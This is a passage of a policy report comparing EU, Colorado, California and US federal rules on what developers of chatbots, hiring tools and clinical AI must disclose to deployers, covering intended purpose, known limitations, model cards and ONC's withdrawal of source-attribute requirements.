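A company that sells a finished chatbot again faces the problem of stating the purpose of a product with endless uses. It could sell the chatbot for everything and forbid a few uses in a usage policy. But if that were enough to avoid the high-risk duties, the developer of a chatbot that recruiters use every day could avoid them by adding one sentence to its policy.

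Paragraphs 10 to 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would prevent this. Paragraph 10 restates the Act's definition of intended purpose. Under paragraph 11, developers should describe what the system does and what it is for, "leaving no ambiguity", including each context it is meant for. Under paragraph 12, which covers general-purpose systems, the Commission would treat high-risk uses of a broadly marketed product as intended unless the company consistently excludes them. It would disregard an exclusion that the company's examples or product positioning contradict.

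A valid exclusion must be clear, concrete and consistent across all materials. "Not for high-risk applications" is probably not concrete enough, because few recruiters know that the phrase covers their work. "Do not use this product to rank, score or reject job applicants" should be valid if it appears where customers will see it and nothing else contradicts it.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads paragraph 12 as presuming that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. It notes that many developers explicitly advertise uses in human resources, recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions. Smith (2026) draws the same conclusion in *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default*.

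The Commission consulted on the draft guidelines until 23 June. In *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), the law firm Jones Day expected a final text before the high-risk duties start, but none seems to have appeared by early December 2026. It also expects authorities to use the guidelines as a benchmark, although they won't be binding. Those authorities are mostly national, and some countries are behind. By March 2026, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single point of contact for market surveillance, according to a parliamentary briefing that 高 cites.

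### Colorado's exemption for conversational tools

Colorado gives a usage policy more weight. Its *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, regulates "covered ADMT", meaning automated decision-making technology that materially influences a "consequential decision" about a person. Consequential decisions concern access to, or the terms of, education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services.

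The bill exempts technology that communicates with consumers in ordinary language to inform them, answer questions, make recommendations or generate content. The exemption applies only if nobody has contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended the tool for use in a consequential decision, and an acceptable use policy prohibits using its output in one. As in the EU draft, a ban that the company's marketing contradicts has no effect. But Colorado does not require the company to repeat the ban in its marketing. A marketing page that offers help "for every team" without mentioning hiring appears to satisfy the first condition.

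The exemption requires that the tool not be intended "by a person" for such decisions, but the bill doesn't specify whose intention counts. If only the seller's counts, an employer could break the usage policy by ranking applicants with the chatbot and owe them no notice, because the chatbot would not legally be decision-making technology. If the employer's intention counts too, the exemption ends as soon as the employer deliberately uses the chatbot this way. The second reading fits the phrase "a person" better and avoids rewarding the employer for breaking the policy.

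In Colorado, even without the exemption, a developer owes deployers documentation only if someone marketed, configured, contracted, sold or licensed the technology to influence consequential decisions. A developer whose materials never mention such decisions may well owe nothing, whereas under the EU draft the same omission would make its chatbot high-risk.

Colorado and the EU also differ on companies that supply only the model. In Colorado, a company that makes a component is not a "developer" if someone builds the component into a covered ADMT without the company's actual knowledge. That gives model suppliers a reason not to ask what their customers are building. The EU requires them to give customers documentation whether or not they know this.

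### One chatbot under both rules

Suppose a company sells an office chatbot to businesses as "one assistant for every team". Its usage policy forbids customers from using the output in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education, insurance, health care or public benefits. But its website has a page for HR departments with the line "Paste in 200 CVs and get a shortlist in minutes". DLA Piper's description suggests that such a page would not be unusual.

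The outcome in both places depends on the personnel page. Under the EU draft, the company is promoting a listed high-risk use, so its ban on that use does not keep the chatbot out of the high-risk category. From December 2027, a new chatbot like this one would need instructions that state its level of accuracy in ranking applicants, and it would have to meet the other high-risk requirements. In Colorado, the company has advertised the tool for a consequential decision, so it loses the exemption and will have to give deployers documentation. The table shows what happens if the company changes its materials.

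| What the company publishes | EU draft guidelines | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Ban in the policy; page promoting CV shortlists | High-risk | Not exempt |
| Ban in the policy only; "for every team"; no personnel page | Probably high-risk | Exempt, unless someone configures or intends the tool for such decisions |
| No ban; "for every team"; no personnel page | High-risk | Not exempt, but the developer may owe no documentation |
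| Policy allows use in hiring if a person reviews each result | High-risk | Not exempt |
| Same ban in the policy, instructions and marketing | Not high-risk for hiring | Exempt, with the same proviso |

The second row is the hardest to decide under the EU draft. The policy excludes hiring, and the website doesn't mention hiring. However, the company presents the chatbot as suitable for every team, which includes the personnel department, and a customer who reads only the website would not learn of the ban. The draft requires limits to be consistent across all materials, so the company should expect to lose.

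Requiring human review, as in the fourth row, does not change the chatbot's status in the EU, where a human reviewer does not take a system off the high-risk list. Permitting a use on condition of human review also does not qualify for Colorado's exemption, which requires a prohibition.

A company that sells in both Colorado and the EU also can't reuse one market's ban in the other, because Colorado's list includes housing while the EU's includes policing and border control.

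A company that bans the use of its chatbot for hiring decisions cannot safely apply the same ban to its model. If it does, a customer that uses the model to build a tool for ranking job applicants breaches its contract merely by building the tool, and the company can use the ban as an excuse not to answer the customer's questions about how the model treats applicants. A company that wants to sell to such customers needs a separate acceptable use policy for the model.

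### Is the Commission's reading too broad?

Developers have reasonable objections to paragraph 12. The law firm DLA Piper says it "may set a high bar". *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, lists the treatment of general-purpose AI among the principles that in some cases significantly broaden the high-risk rules.

One objection to treating silence as intention is that the Act defines intended purpose as the use "as specified" in the developer's materials, and a company that never mentions hiring has arguably specified nothing about it. Treating silence this way also makes intended use harder to separate from foreseeable misuse, though paragraph 10 of the same draft distinguishes them.

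The test is also very wide in practice. The Commission would apply it in particular to uses that are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do, and a current chatbot can read CVs, mark essays, assess loan applications and summarise asylum files. The developer would have to test the chatbot and publish an accuracy level for each of these uses, including for particular groups of people where appropriate. Hardly any company could do this well for every listed use, and most will choose to exclude the uses instead.

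The case for the Commission's reading is strongest when the marketing contradicts the ban. The Act expressly counts promotional material, so a page offering shortlists specifies a use just as a manual would. Fairness to competitors also supports this reading. The developer of a dedicated ranking tool has to test it on thousands of applications and publish the errors. Without the Commission's reading, a chatbot seller that promises the same shortlist would avoid that expense by banning the use in its terms of service, and the employer would get no error rates from it. The seller chose to advertise the use and can stop at any time.

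The rule on silence has weaker support in the text, but there is a good practical argument for it. Without it, developers would learn to write "for every team" and leave out "recruitment", while recruiters kept using the product as before. The developer can easily prevent this by saying what the chatbot is not for, whereas applicants can't protect themselves because they may never learn that a chatbot read their CV.

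Still, the rule could easily lead developers to put a paragraph of standard exclusions on every product page, which customers would ignore as they do most terms and conditions. An employer that used the chatbot for hiring anyway would have less information than before, because a company that officially forbids this use has no reason to publish how often its chatbot overlooks suitable applicants. Authorities could reduce this risk by examining the product as well as the text around it. A built-in template called "rank these candidates" contradicts a ban as clearly as an advertisement does, and the draft already refers to examples and product positioning. A developer that is serious about its ban could also train the chatbot to decline such requests. This should help its case under the draft, since a use that the product refuses is harder to call feasible.

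## What must developers tell deployers under US state law?

From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require sellers of applicant-ranking software to document it for the employers who use it. The EU will do the same eleven months later. Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189 on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose*, which accompanies the state's draft rules. The act covers decisions that deployers make from 1 January 2027, however old the software is, so Colorado has no equivalent of the EU's exemption for products already on the market.

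The act applies only to covered ADMT, such as a ranking tool. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that it has no minimum company size and includes nonprofits. The documentation duties don't cover medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration oversees, or most hospital uses other than hiring.

### What the developer must hand over

Section 6-1-1702 requires the developer to make the following available to each deployer, in a form that the deployer can reasonably understand:

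- a general statement of the tool's intended uses and its known harmful or inappropriate uses
- the categories of data that the developer used to train it, "to the extent known"
- its known limitations, including known risks and the circumstances in which nobody should use it
- instructions for appropriate use, monitoring and, where applicable, meaningful human review
- whatever the deployer reasonably needs for its own notices to the people it makes decisions about

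The last item affects what a rejected job applicant can find out. When a covered tool helps an employer reject someone, the employer has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's role in it. The employer must also tell the applicant how to request further details, such as the tool's name, version and developer, and the sources of the personal data. But it must provide those details only to the extent that the developer supplied them.

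Human review also depends on the documentation. Under the act, a review is meaningful only if a trained person with authority to change the decision looks at the primary evidence and does not default to the tool's output. That person must also have access to information about the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of input and the principal factors behind it, most of which a recruiter could hardly work out from the screen.

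The developer must also notify deployers of material updates within a reasonable time. These include changes to the model's parameters or default settings that are likely to affect its performance in a way that matters for the intended use. For example, if quarterly retraining changes which applicants get low marks, the developer should tell employers. Public release notes are enough, as long as the developer tells each deployer directly that it has published them.

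### What "known" does to the duty

Suppose two companies sell ranking tools in Colorado. One tests its tool and finds that it gives low marks to suitable applicants who write in a second language more often than to others. The company now knows of a limitation and must disclose it. Its competitor never runs the test. The competitor's tool may be worse, but its documentation can truthfully state:

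> We know of no group of applicants for whom the tool performs less well.

An employer that compares the two documents may well buy the untested tool.

Nothing in section 6-1-1702 obliges a developer to test. The legislature also seems to have chosen the word "known" deliberately, because elsewhere in the same act it went further. A developer must give notice of an update that it "knows or reasonably should know" is likely to affect performance. The Colorado General Assembly could have used that phrase for limitations and did not, so a court would probably ask only what the developer actually knew. (The Attorney General could reply that the act says "actual knowledge" when it means that, in its exemption for makers of components. This seems the weaker argument.)

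A developer may learn of a limitation later, however. If an employer in Denver notices the problem with second-language applicants and reports it, the developer then knows about it and must tell its other customers too, because the duty to give notice covers changes to a tool's limitations.

It is less clear whether a lack of testing is itself a known limitation. The competitor knows that it never tested second-language applicants, and an employer would want to know that too. In its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the Colorado Department of Law asked the public whether the rules should require developers to disclose any testing, with its methods and results, and to say so if they did none. The department probably would not have needed to ask if the act already clearly required this. Its statement of purpose lists testing among the subjects of the draft rule on developers, but the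 August text of that rule does not mention it.

Requiring developers to disclose that they did no testing would place almost no burden on them, and it would remove most of the advantage of not testing. This requirement would also arguably only clarify what a "limitation" is, whereas requiring tests would need a new law.

### What Colorado dropped from its 2024 act

Senate Bill 24-205, which the new act replaced, would have given developers more reason to look for their systems' limitations. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, describes it as the first comprehensive state AI law in the US to impose a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of high-risk systems. Deployers would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks" of algorithmic discrimination, wording reprinted in a later Colorado General Assembly bill. Senate Bill 24-205 would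 also have required developers to document reasonably foreseeable limitations and how they had evaluated the system before selling it.

A developer that never checked how its tool treats second-language applicants would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable care, because the problem is easy to foresee. The 2024 act therefore came close to requiring such tests, though not explicitly.

Colorado's replacement for its 2024 AI act drops the duty of reasonable care, mandatory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and detailed consumer disclosures, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*, a law firm's summary. Losing the impact assessments also matters for documentation, because a deployer that has to write one has a reason to press its supplier for figures. The 2024 act never took effect, so nobody knows whether its stricter wording would have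 produced better documents.

### How the August draft rules sharpen the act

Colorado's Attorney General, who heads the state's Department of Law, can adopt rules to clarify the act. The department published a first draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, in August 2026. Rule 5 keeps the word "known" but sets a standard for how developers describe what they know. Their documentation must give deployers "a meaningful understanding and accurate expectations" of the tool's known limitations, its known risks and the circumstances in which they should not use it. A developer that has measured how much results vary would fail that standard if it wrote only that "results may vary".

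The draft is also more specific about uses. Under the act alone, "supports talent acquisition teams" might pass as a general statement of intended uses. Under Rule 5, the developer would have to describe the types of consequential decision for which the tool is intended, and the types for which it is not intended or is known to be harmful or inappropriate. For a ranking tool the entry might read:

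> Use the tool to decide whom to interview. Do not use it to set pay, choose staff for promotion or dismiss anyone.

This is still less than the EU's definition of intended purpose requires. "Whom to interview" is a type of decision, so the developer could disclose only that, without mentioning that it designed the tool for office jobs.

The draft is less strict about instructions. A developer "should" specify the data that the tool needs, ways to monitor it and, as appropriate, how to find the main factors behind a particular result, but the word "should" presumably leaves the developer free not to. In the same part of the draft, however, the developer must describe its training data in meaningful detail and state whether the data is sensitive or biometric.

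The rule on trade secrets may matter more. The act lets a developer protect them, but under the draft, a developer that withholds something must cite its legal authority for doing so and still provide enough information to satisfy section 6-1-1702 in a form that does not reveal the secret. The developer of the ranking tool could therefore withhold its scoring formula, but it could not use the formula's secrecy as a reason to leave out a known weakness.

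Rule 4 covers "midstream developers", companies that build someone else's covered ADMT into their own covered products and supply those products to others. If customers configure the product further before using it, the midstream developer must make reasonable efforts to obtain the component's documentation and must pass all of it on. The department's example is a company that sells an application built on other companies' language models.

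The rule is weak in that case because the act exempts model suppliers that don't know what their customers are building, so there may be no documentation to obtain. The draft also cites the wrong section, the one on notices to consumers, presumably by mistake.

The EU requires companies that receive a model's documentation to keep it confidential, while Colorado's draft requires them to give it to their customers. A company that sells in both places should ask its model supplier for a version that it may share.

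Two industry groups want firmer limits on who counts as a developer. SIFMA's *Comments on the Proposed Automated Decision-Making Technology and Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (2026), a letter from the US securities industry's trade association, argues that a bank should not become a developer by adjusting the settings of a tool it has bought. The act already mostly meets this request, because it excludes firms that develop a system only for internal purposes and do not offer it to others. NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, argues that the developer of a general-purpose tool should not take on duties just because a customer independently configures the tool for consequential decisions. NetChoice has the stronger case, because the act covers a tool that was "configured" for such decisions and does not specify by whom.

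### The October draft, the hearing and the lawsuit

The department had promised any revisions by 23 September and published an interim draft on 6 October. The most detailed public criticism of the draft is *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a letter to the Attorney General written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation.

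The Chamber welcomed one change that affects how many tools need documentation. In August the department had proposed two tests for whether a tool "materially influences" a decision, one of which would have covered every output with more than a trifling impact. The department chose the other, narrower test, under which a tool's output may not count if other, independent information played a significantly larger role. An employer that interviews only the ten highest-ranked applicants would still be using covered ADMT, but one with the same software might not be if its recruiters study every application. The developer can't tell which kind of employer it is selling to, so sending the documentation to all of them would be sensible.

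The interim draft presumes material influence when the decision-maker saw the tool's output and the decision agrees with it. Crenshaw objects that a careful reviewer will often agree with an accurate tool for independent reasons. That is true, but a reviewer who accepts the output without thinking will agree even more often. The employer can rebut the presumption and is the only party with the records to do so.

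Another dispute is over whether deployers must name their sources of personal data, including data brokers and social media companies. The draft would require this, and it presumes that deployers know which sources their vendors use. The Chamber considers the requirement unworkable for companies with many suppliers and wants deployers to disclose only categories of source. The act requires deployers to disclose "types, categories, and sources", which suggests that a source is more specific than a category. If the provision survives, employers will need to get the names from their developers, who arguably must already provide them because deployers need that information for their notices.

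The Chamber also asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The department offered only a statement in its cover letter that the Attorney General would at first concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations." Crenshaw notes that such a statement isn't binding.

Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that groups from technology, banking and other industries complained at the 26 October public hearing about the short timetable and possible conflicts with existing law. In comments with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) called the proposed rules a positive step but identified provisions that deployers could use to evade responsibility. EPIC counsel Kara Williams made the same point in her testimony.

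xAI sued over the 2024 act in April 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the case was continuing in October and that enforcement was suspended. It is unclear how far a challenge to the old act threatens its replacement.

No final rules seem to have appeared by early December. The act does not make its 1 January effective date conditional on the Attorney General finishing the rules, although Davis Polk describes it that way. The Attorney General must adopt rules on consumer notices and rights by that date, but rules on developer documentation are optional. Developers should therefore assume that section 6-1-1702 will apply on 1 January even if no rules are final.

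A deployer that receives poor documentation can complain but cannot sue under the act, because only the Attorney General can enforce it. Until 2030, a developer will normally get 60 days to fix a violation, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature budgeted $46,190 to implement the act in 2026–27, assuming the department needs another two-fifths of a full-time employee.

### California and Connecticut

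California's regulations on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027, but they mostly govern what a deployer tells consumers. They apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue, and only to technology that substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't cover a ranking tool if the recruiter using it understands the output, analyses it with the other relevant information and has authority to decide differently.

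Where the regulations do apply, Zweifel-Keegan explains, the business must tell people beforehand which categories of personal information affect the output and how it will use that output. It will often have to ask the developer for this information. The regulations also require a company that supplies the technology for significant decisions to give its customers the available facts they need for a risk assessment. "Available" has the same weakness as Colorado's "known", because it doesn't require anyone to measure an error rate.

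Connecticut's CART Act began to impose duties on 1 October 2026. According to Mills, one requires employers to disclose in official notices of mass layoffs whether AI was involved. This informs workers and officials, but it doesn't require the company that built the employer's software to give the employer any documentation.

### Colorado's list beside the EU's

The table compares section 6-1-1702 with Article 13 of the EU's AI Act. It mentions Colorado's draft rules only where they would add something.

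| Item | EU | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's identity | Name and contact details | No separate item, but the deployer needs the name for its notices |
| Intended use | Purpose, with the specific context and conditions of use | A general statement; under the draft rules, types of decision |
| Uses to avoid | Foreseeable misuse that may create risks | Known harmful or inappropriate uses; circumstances in which not to use the tool |
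| Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Always, with metrics for accuracy | Only as a known limitation |
| Performance for particular groups | "When appropriate" | Only as a known limitation |
| Other risks | Known or foreseeable | Known |
| Training data | "When appropriate", and input specifications may be enough | Categories, to the extent known |
| Explaining and interpreting output | "Where applicable" | No separate item; under the draft rules, developers "should" explain how to find the main factors |
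| Human oversight | Always | Instructions for human review, where applicable |
| Monitoring and logs | How to collect, store and interpret logs, "where relevant" | Instructions for monitoring |
| Changes | Those planned in advance | Notice of every material update |
| Computing resources, lifetime, maintenance | Always | None |
| Information for notices to affected people | No separate item | Always |
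| Notice that the developer has withheld something | None | Yes, for information that the deployer needs for its notices; under the draft rules, for every item |

Colorado's list is better on changes than Article 13, which covers only those the developer planned before the sale. A Colorado employer should also hear about unplanned changes. Colorado is firmer on training data too, because a developer can't avoid this disclosure by describing file formats instead.

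The row on accuracy matters most to an employer choosing a tool. The EU requires the developer of a high-risk system to state its level of accuracy, and therefore to measure it, while Colorado lets a developer omit accuracy if it has never tested it. The EU's duty may partly make up for this difference when a company sells in both markets. If a developer tests its ranking tool for European customers and finds that it overlooks second-language applicants, it also knows of that limitation when it sells the tool in Colorado. The developer could object that the test used German CVs and that the tool may treat English ones differently. That would be a reason to explain the result to Colorado employers, and perhaps to repeat the test in English, but hardly a reason to leave the result out.

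## What must hospitals be told about clinical AI?

Colorado's act leaves most clinical AI to other regulators, so American hospitals buying it must rely mainly on federal law for disclosures. For example, if a hospital wants software that warns nurses when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the seller's disclosure duties depend on whether the software is legally a medical device and which company supplies it.

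The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software for diagnosing or treating disease. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the certification programme for electronic health record software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software for clinicians can fall outside the legal definition of a device, and so outside FDA regulation, if it doesn't analyse images or signals and lets clinicians check the basis of each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

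A tool can fall under both regimes. Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data Technology and Interoperability* explains that ONC's definition of a predictive tool covers software that looks for tumours in an image as well as software that estimates the risk of sepsis. A tool can also fall under neither regime if it isn't a device and a start-up sells it directly to the hospital.

### AI that is a medical device

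Device makers had labelling duties long before they used AI. For a device that only clinicians may order or use, FDA regulations require labelling to cover its indications (intended uses), hazards, contraindications, side effects and precautions. These categories suit a scalpel or a pacemaker well enough, but none would naturally lead a manufacturer to describe the patients whose records were used to train a model.

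In January 2025, the FDA proposed to fill that gap with draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. A summary by the law firm King & Spalding, *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*, lists what the labelling should contain. It should disclose that the device uses AI and describe the model's inputs and outputs, its architecture, the data behind it and how far it automates a task. It should also give performance results, all known limitations and instructions for installation, use and performance monitoring. The draft calls for results for subgroups of patients as well as an overall figure, and for all of the information to be written at a reading level that suits the intended user.

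For a sepsis alert, the limitations entry might read (the figures are invented):

> Of 500 ward patients who developed sepsis, the alert identified 350 before their doctors did. Among patients on chemotherapy, it identified 12 of 40. We have not tested it in intensive care or on anyone under 18.

A hospital with a large cancer unit learns from this that it can't rely on the alert there.

The FDA also recommends a model card, a short structured summary of a model and its performance. According to Mondaq's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient*, the draft's appendices include a sample card and a sample 510(k) summary that contains one. A 510(k) is an application to sell a device on the grounds that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and the FDA publishes the summaries. Hospitals would therefore have access to a card in the summary before they buy, while a card that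 comes only with the product may arrive after they sign the contract. Audits have found that current summaries often omit the kind of details a model card provides.

The draft is not yet final, as far as public records show. In a February 2026 copy of its device guidance agenda, the FDA listed the final version on the lower-priority "B-list". Chen (2026) still treated it as a draft in May in *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance*, an industry guide. In August the agency published a separate discussion paper on generative AI to ask for views on the technology's "unique risks" and its promise for patient care, according to Reuter (2026) in *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*. A manufacturer can't list every output of a device that writes free text, so a fixed label suits such devices less well.

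Even a final version would not bind manufacturers. But a manufacturer includes the labelling in its application, and an FDA reviewer who finds no subgroup results can ask for them before the device goes on sale. The developer of a ranking tool in the EU certifies its own instructions, so no such reviewer will check them before the tool is sold.

### What EU device law requires

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation already requires instructions for use, and Section 23.4 of its Annex I lists what they must contain. The manufacturer must state the intended purpose, with indications, contraindications, patient groups and intended users as appropriate. It must also give the device's performance characteristics, any residual risks and side effects, and any special training that users need. For software, it must specify the minimum hardware, network and security measures.

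This list describes the intended patients more fully than Article 13 of the AI Act, because it names patient groups and contraindications. Unlike Article 13, however, it has no entry for training data. It also does not separately require results for subgroups. "Performance characteristics" could cover them, but a manufacturer could also meet that requirement with one overall figure.

Most diagnostic AI will eventually need both sets of information. EU device law requires a notified body to assess most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, which makes that software high-risk under the AI Act. Unlike machinery, medical devices stayed in the Act's main high-risk regime after the Digital Omnibus. In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving them out too, as part of a separate revision of device law. Manufacturers may combine the paperwork, so a hospital should receive one set of instructions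 covering both laws.

| Item | FDA draft | EU device law | AI Act, from August 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Intended use and users | Purpose, indications, patient groups, users | Purpose, with context and conditions |
| Training data | Yes | No separate item | "When appropriate"; input specifications may be enough |
| Performance | Results and metrics | "Performance characteristics" | Accuracy with metrics, robustness, cybersecurity |
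| Subgroups | Yes | No separate item | "When appropriate" |
| Limits and risks | All known limitations | Residual risks, contraindications, side effects, warnings | Known or foreseeable risks |
| After installation | Performance monitoring | Maintenance | Maintenance; logs "where relevant" |
| Binding now? | No | Yes | No |

The FDA's draft is the most useful of the three for a hospital judging whether a tool will work on its own patients, but it is the only one that will never be binding.

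### Prediction tools inside the health record

Many of the prediction tools hospitals use come with their electronic health record software. The best known is a sepsis model from Epic, the largest American supplier. Hundreds of hospitals used it before outside researchers reported that it missed most sepsis cases at their own hospital. ONC, the federal health IT office, addressed such tools in HTI-1, a rule on certified health software published in January 2024. Developers can choose whether to certify their software, but hospitals need certified software for Medicare's interoperability programme, and 96% of hospitals had it in 2021.

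HTI-1 covers any technology that learns relationships from training data and uses them to predict, classify, recommend, evaluate or analyse. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that developers of certified software do not have to include such a tool, but those that do must give users its "source attributes", a set of plain-language descriptions. The text of the rule, in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), lists 31 of them in nine groups. Here they are with invented entries for a sepsis alert.

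| Group | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Developer, funding and output | "We built and paid for the alert. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100." |
| Purpose, patients, users and role in the decision | "It prompts a nurse to examine an adult on a general ward. It does not order treatment." |
| Uses to avoid, known risks and limits | "Do not use it in intensive care." |
| Development data and inputs | "We used 160,000 stays at five city teaching hospitals. The inputs include age but not race." |
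| Approach to fairness | "We compared missed cases by sex, age and race, and retrained the model when they differed." |
| External validation | "A university team tested it at two rural hospitals." |
| Measures of performance and fairness | "It found seven in ten cases. One alert in five was correct." |
| Continuing checks | "We repeat these measurements every six months." |
| Updates | "We retrain the model once a year." |

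The list of required disclosures is shorter for older decision aids that encode published medical evidence, such as a reminder to vaccinate. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) gives examples of these disclosures, including a citation for the evidence, the funding source, the release date and whether the aid uses demographic data.

For external validation and several other entries, a developer with nothing to report may comply by showing that no information is available. This doesn't require anyone to test, but a hospital comparing two sepsis alerts can see which of them nobody outside the company has checked. Colorado's Department of Law asked the public about a similar disclosure, then left it out of its August draft.

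Under the official interpretation in ONC's *Decision support interventions*, a company that supplies a certified electronic health record must provide the attributes for any tool it offers as part of that product, even if somebody else built the tool. If Epic included a start-up's sepsis alert in its product, for example, it would have to get details of the training data, fairness tests and limits from the start-up, and could make providing them a condition of the deal.

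But if the hospital buys the same alert directly from the start-up, nobody has to give it the attributes. C&M Health Law's *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations* (2024) notes that this holds even when the alert draws its data from the certified record and shows its results there. For outside tools, certified software only has to let the hospital record the attributes itself, which helps only if the start-up supplies them.

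### The label copied from medicines

Many of these attributes resemble those in an earlier proposal, the "Model Facts" label. Mark Sendak and colleagues at Duke University published it in 2020 as a one-page counterpart to a drug label, with sections on uses, directions and warnings. They designed it for clinicians at the bedside, who need to know when to use a model and when not to.

The first label described Sepsis Watch, Duke's own sepsis model. It warned clinicians not to use the model in intensive care, or at another hospital, without further evaluation. A ward manager can act on these limits without any training in statistics. Unlike a drug label, it was voluntary, and no regulator had to approve its wording.

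HTI-1 partly changed that. According to *'Model Facts' v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*, from DIHI, the Duke institute that developed the label, ONC cited the label several times in the rule, and the institute then revised it to cover all 31 attributes. Anyone may adapt the label, even commercially, if they credit the team. The legal duty that the second version was made to meet ends this month, after just under two years.

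### Why ONC is withdrawing the requirement

ONC proposed the withdrawal in December 2025 as part of HTI-5, a broad deregulatory rule. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, ONC's summary of the proposal, lists 34 of the 60 certification criteria for removal and a revision to the decision support criterion that would "fully remove" model cards. The final rule came out on 26 October 2026 and removed fewer criteria. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) counts 14 removed, seven revised and 39 kept. The rule still eliminated the model cards and developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. Both requirements end on 28 December 2026, so hospitals can cite them for about three more weeks.

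The motive was partly political. In its proposal, ONC (2025) noted that President Trump had revoked the Biden administration's orders on AI and told agencies to remove obstacles to American leadership in the field. But ONC also made three arguments about the attributes themselves.

The first was that clinicians don't read them. Developers had told ONC that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to do so. ONC added that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed one.

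It also argued that the expected benefits had not appeared. When ONC adopted HTI-1, it estimated that better-informed hospitals would choose more accurate sepsis models and save up to $3 billion over ten years. It had since found no published research showing that the attributes improved how hospitals evaluate or use AI.

The third was unequal treatment. Developers of certified records complained that companies selling similar AI outside the programme faced inconsistent oversight. The start-up's sepsis alert supports their complaint.

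There is little evidence on whether users read the attributes. ONC cited a letter from the EHR Association, which represents the developers who had to supply them. Those developers are also well placed to count how often users open them. When ONC made its proposal, hospitals had had access to the attributes for less than a year, hardly enough time to buy a tool, deploy it and publish a study. But ONC's original $3 billion figure was only a forecast, and supporters of the rule also had little evidence that it worked.

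A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the final rule. Some commenters objected that ONC was considering the wrong readers. The committee that decides whether to buy a model has reason to study its training data, as do the staff who later check whether it performs as promised, but a nurse on shift does not. HTI-1 required access only for "a limited set of identified users", which fits a committee better than the whole staff of a ward.

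That objection seems right, but ONC could have addressed it with a narrower reform, by letting developers send buyers the attributes in a document instead of building them into the software. ONC's estimate of $1.55 billion in savings covers all of HTI-5, so it does not show how much the attributes cost.

In the final rule, ONC maintained that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. Neither fully replaces the source attributes. Many tools inside health records are not devices, so the FDA never reviews them. The discrimination rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use race, sex, age or disability as inputs, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination. From 28 December, developers will no longer have to list those inputs in the source attributes, although hospitals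 will still have to look for them.

The EHR Association (2026) welcomed several of ONC's changes on the day the rule came out, without mentioning the attributes.

### What a hospital can ask for instead

Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and to require them again with every model update. The revised Model Facts form would be convenient to attach, since it already covers the whole list. A contract can also bind sellers that HTI-1 never covered, such as the start-up with the sepsis alert.

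The essay also recommends that hospitals monitor the tools themselves and record how often staff overrule them. Its example is Medicare's trial of AI for deciding whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians then approved more than half of the rest, bringing the total to 84%. The public knows this only because the government kept records and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued to obtain them.

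Small rural hospitals will find both pieces of advice hardest to follow, because they mostly use the AI tools that come with their health record software. If a model was trained on patients at city teaching hospitals, rural hospitals' patients are also the least likely to resemble them.

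## How does a drug label state uses and limits, and does it work?

ONC withdrew its label for hospital AI partly because it had no evidence that anyone read the label. Researchers know much more about drug labels, and have measured how often doctors prescribe outside the approved uses and what doctors do when a label changes.

A US prescription label can run to dozens of pages, and a federal rule governs every section.

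### The sections of a label

The Code of Federal Regulations' *21 CFR § 201.57* (2017) sets the order and required content of a drug label's sections. A label opens with Highlights, a short summary that includes a fixed sentence warning doctors that the summary is incomplete. Any major change stays listed there for at least a year. The full text follows under standard section numbers, so contraindications are in section 4 of every label that follows the rule.

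Cisapride, a heartburn drug sold in the US from 1993 as Propulsid, is a good example because researchers studied what doctors did after its label changed. The label predates the current format, which the FDA set in *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug* (2006), but its content fits under the same headings.

| Section | What it must contain | Cisapride in early 2000 |
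|---|---|---|
| Boxed warning | The gravest risks, if the FDA requires a box | Life-threatening disturbances of heart rhythm |
| Indications | The conditions that the drug treats | Night-time heartburn from acid reflux |
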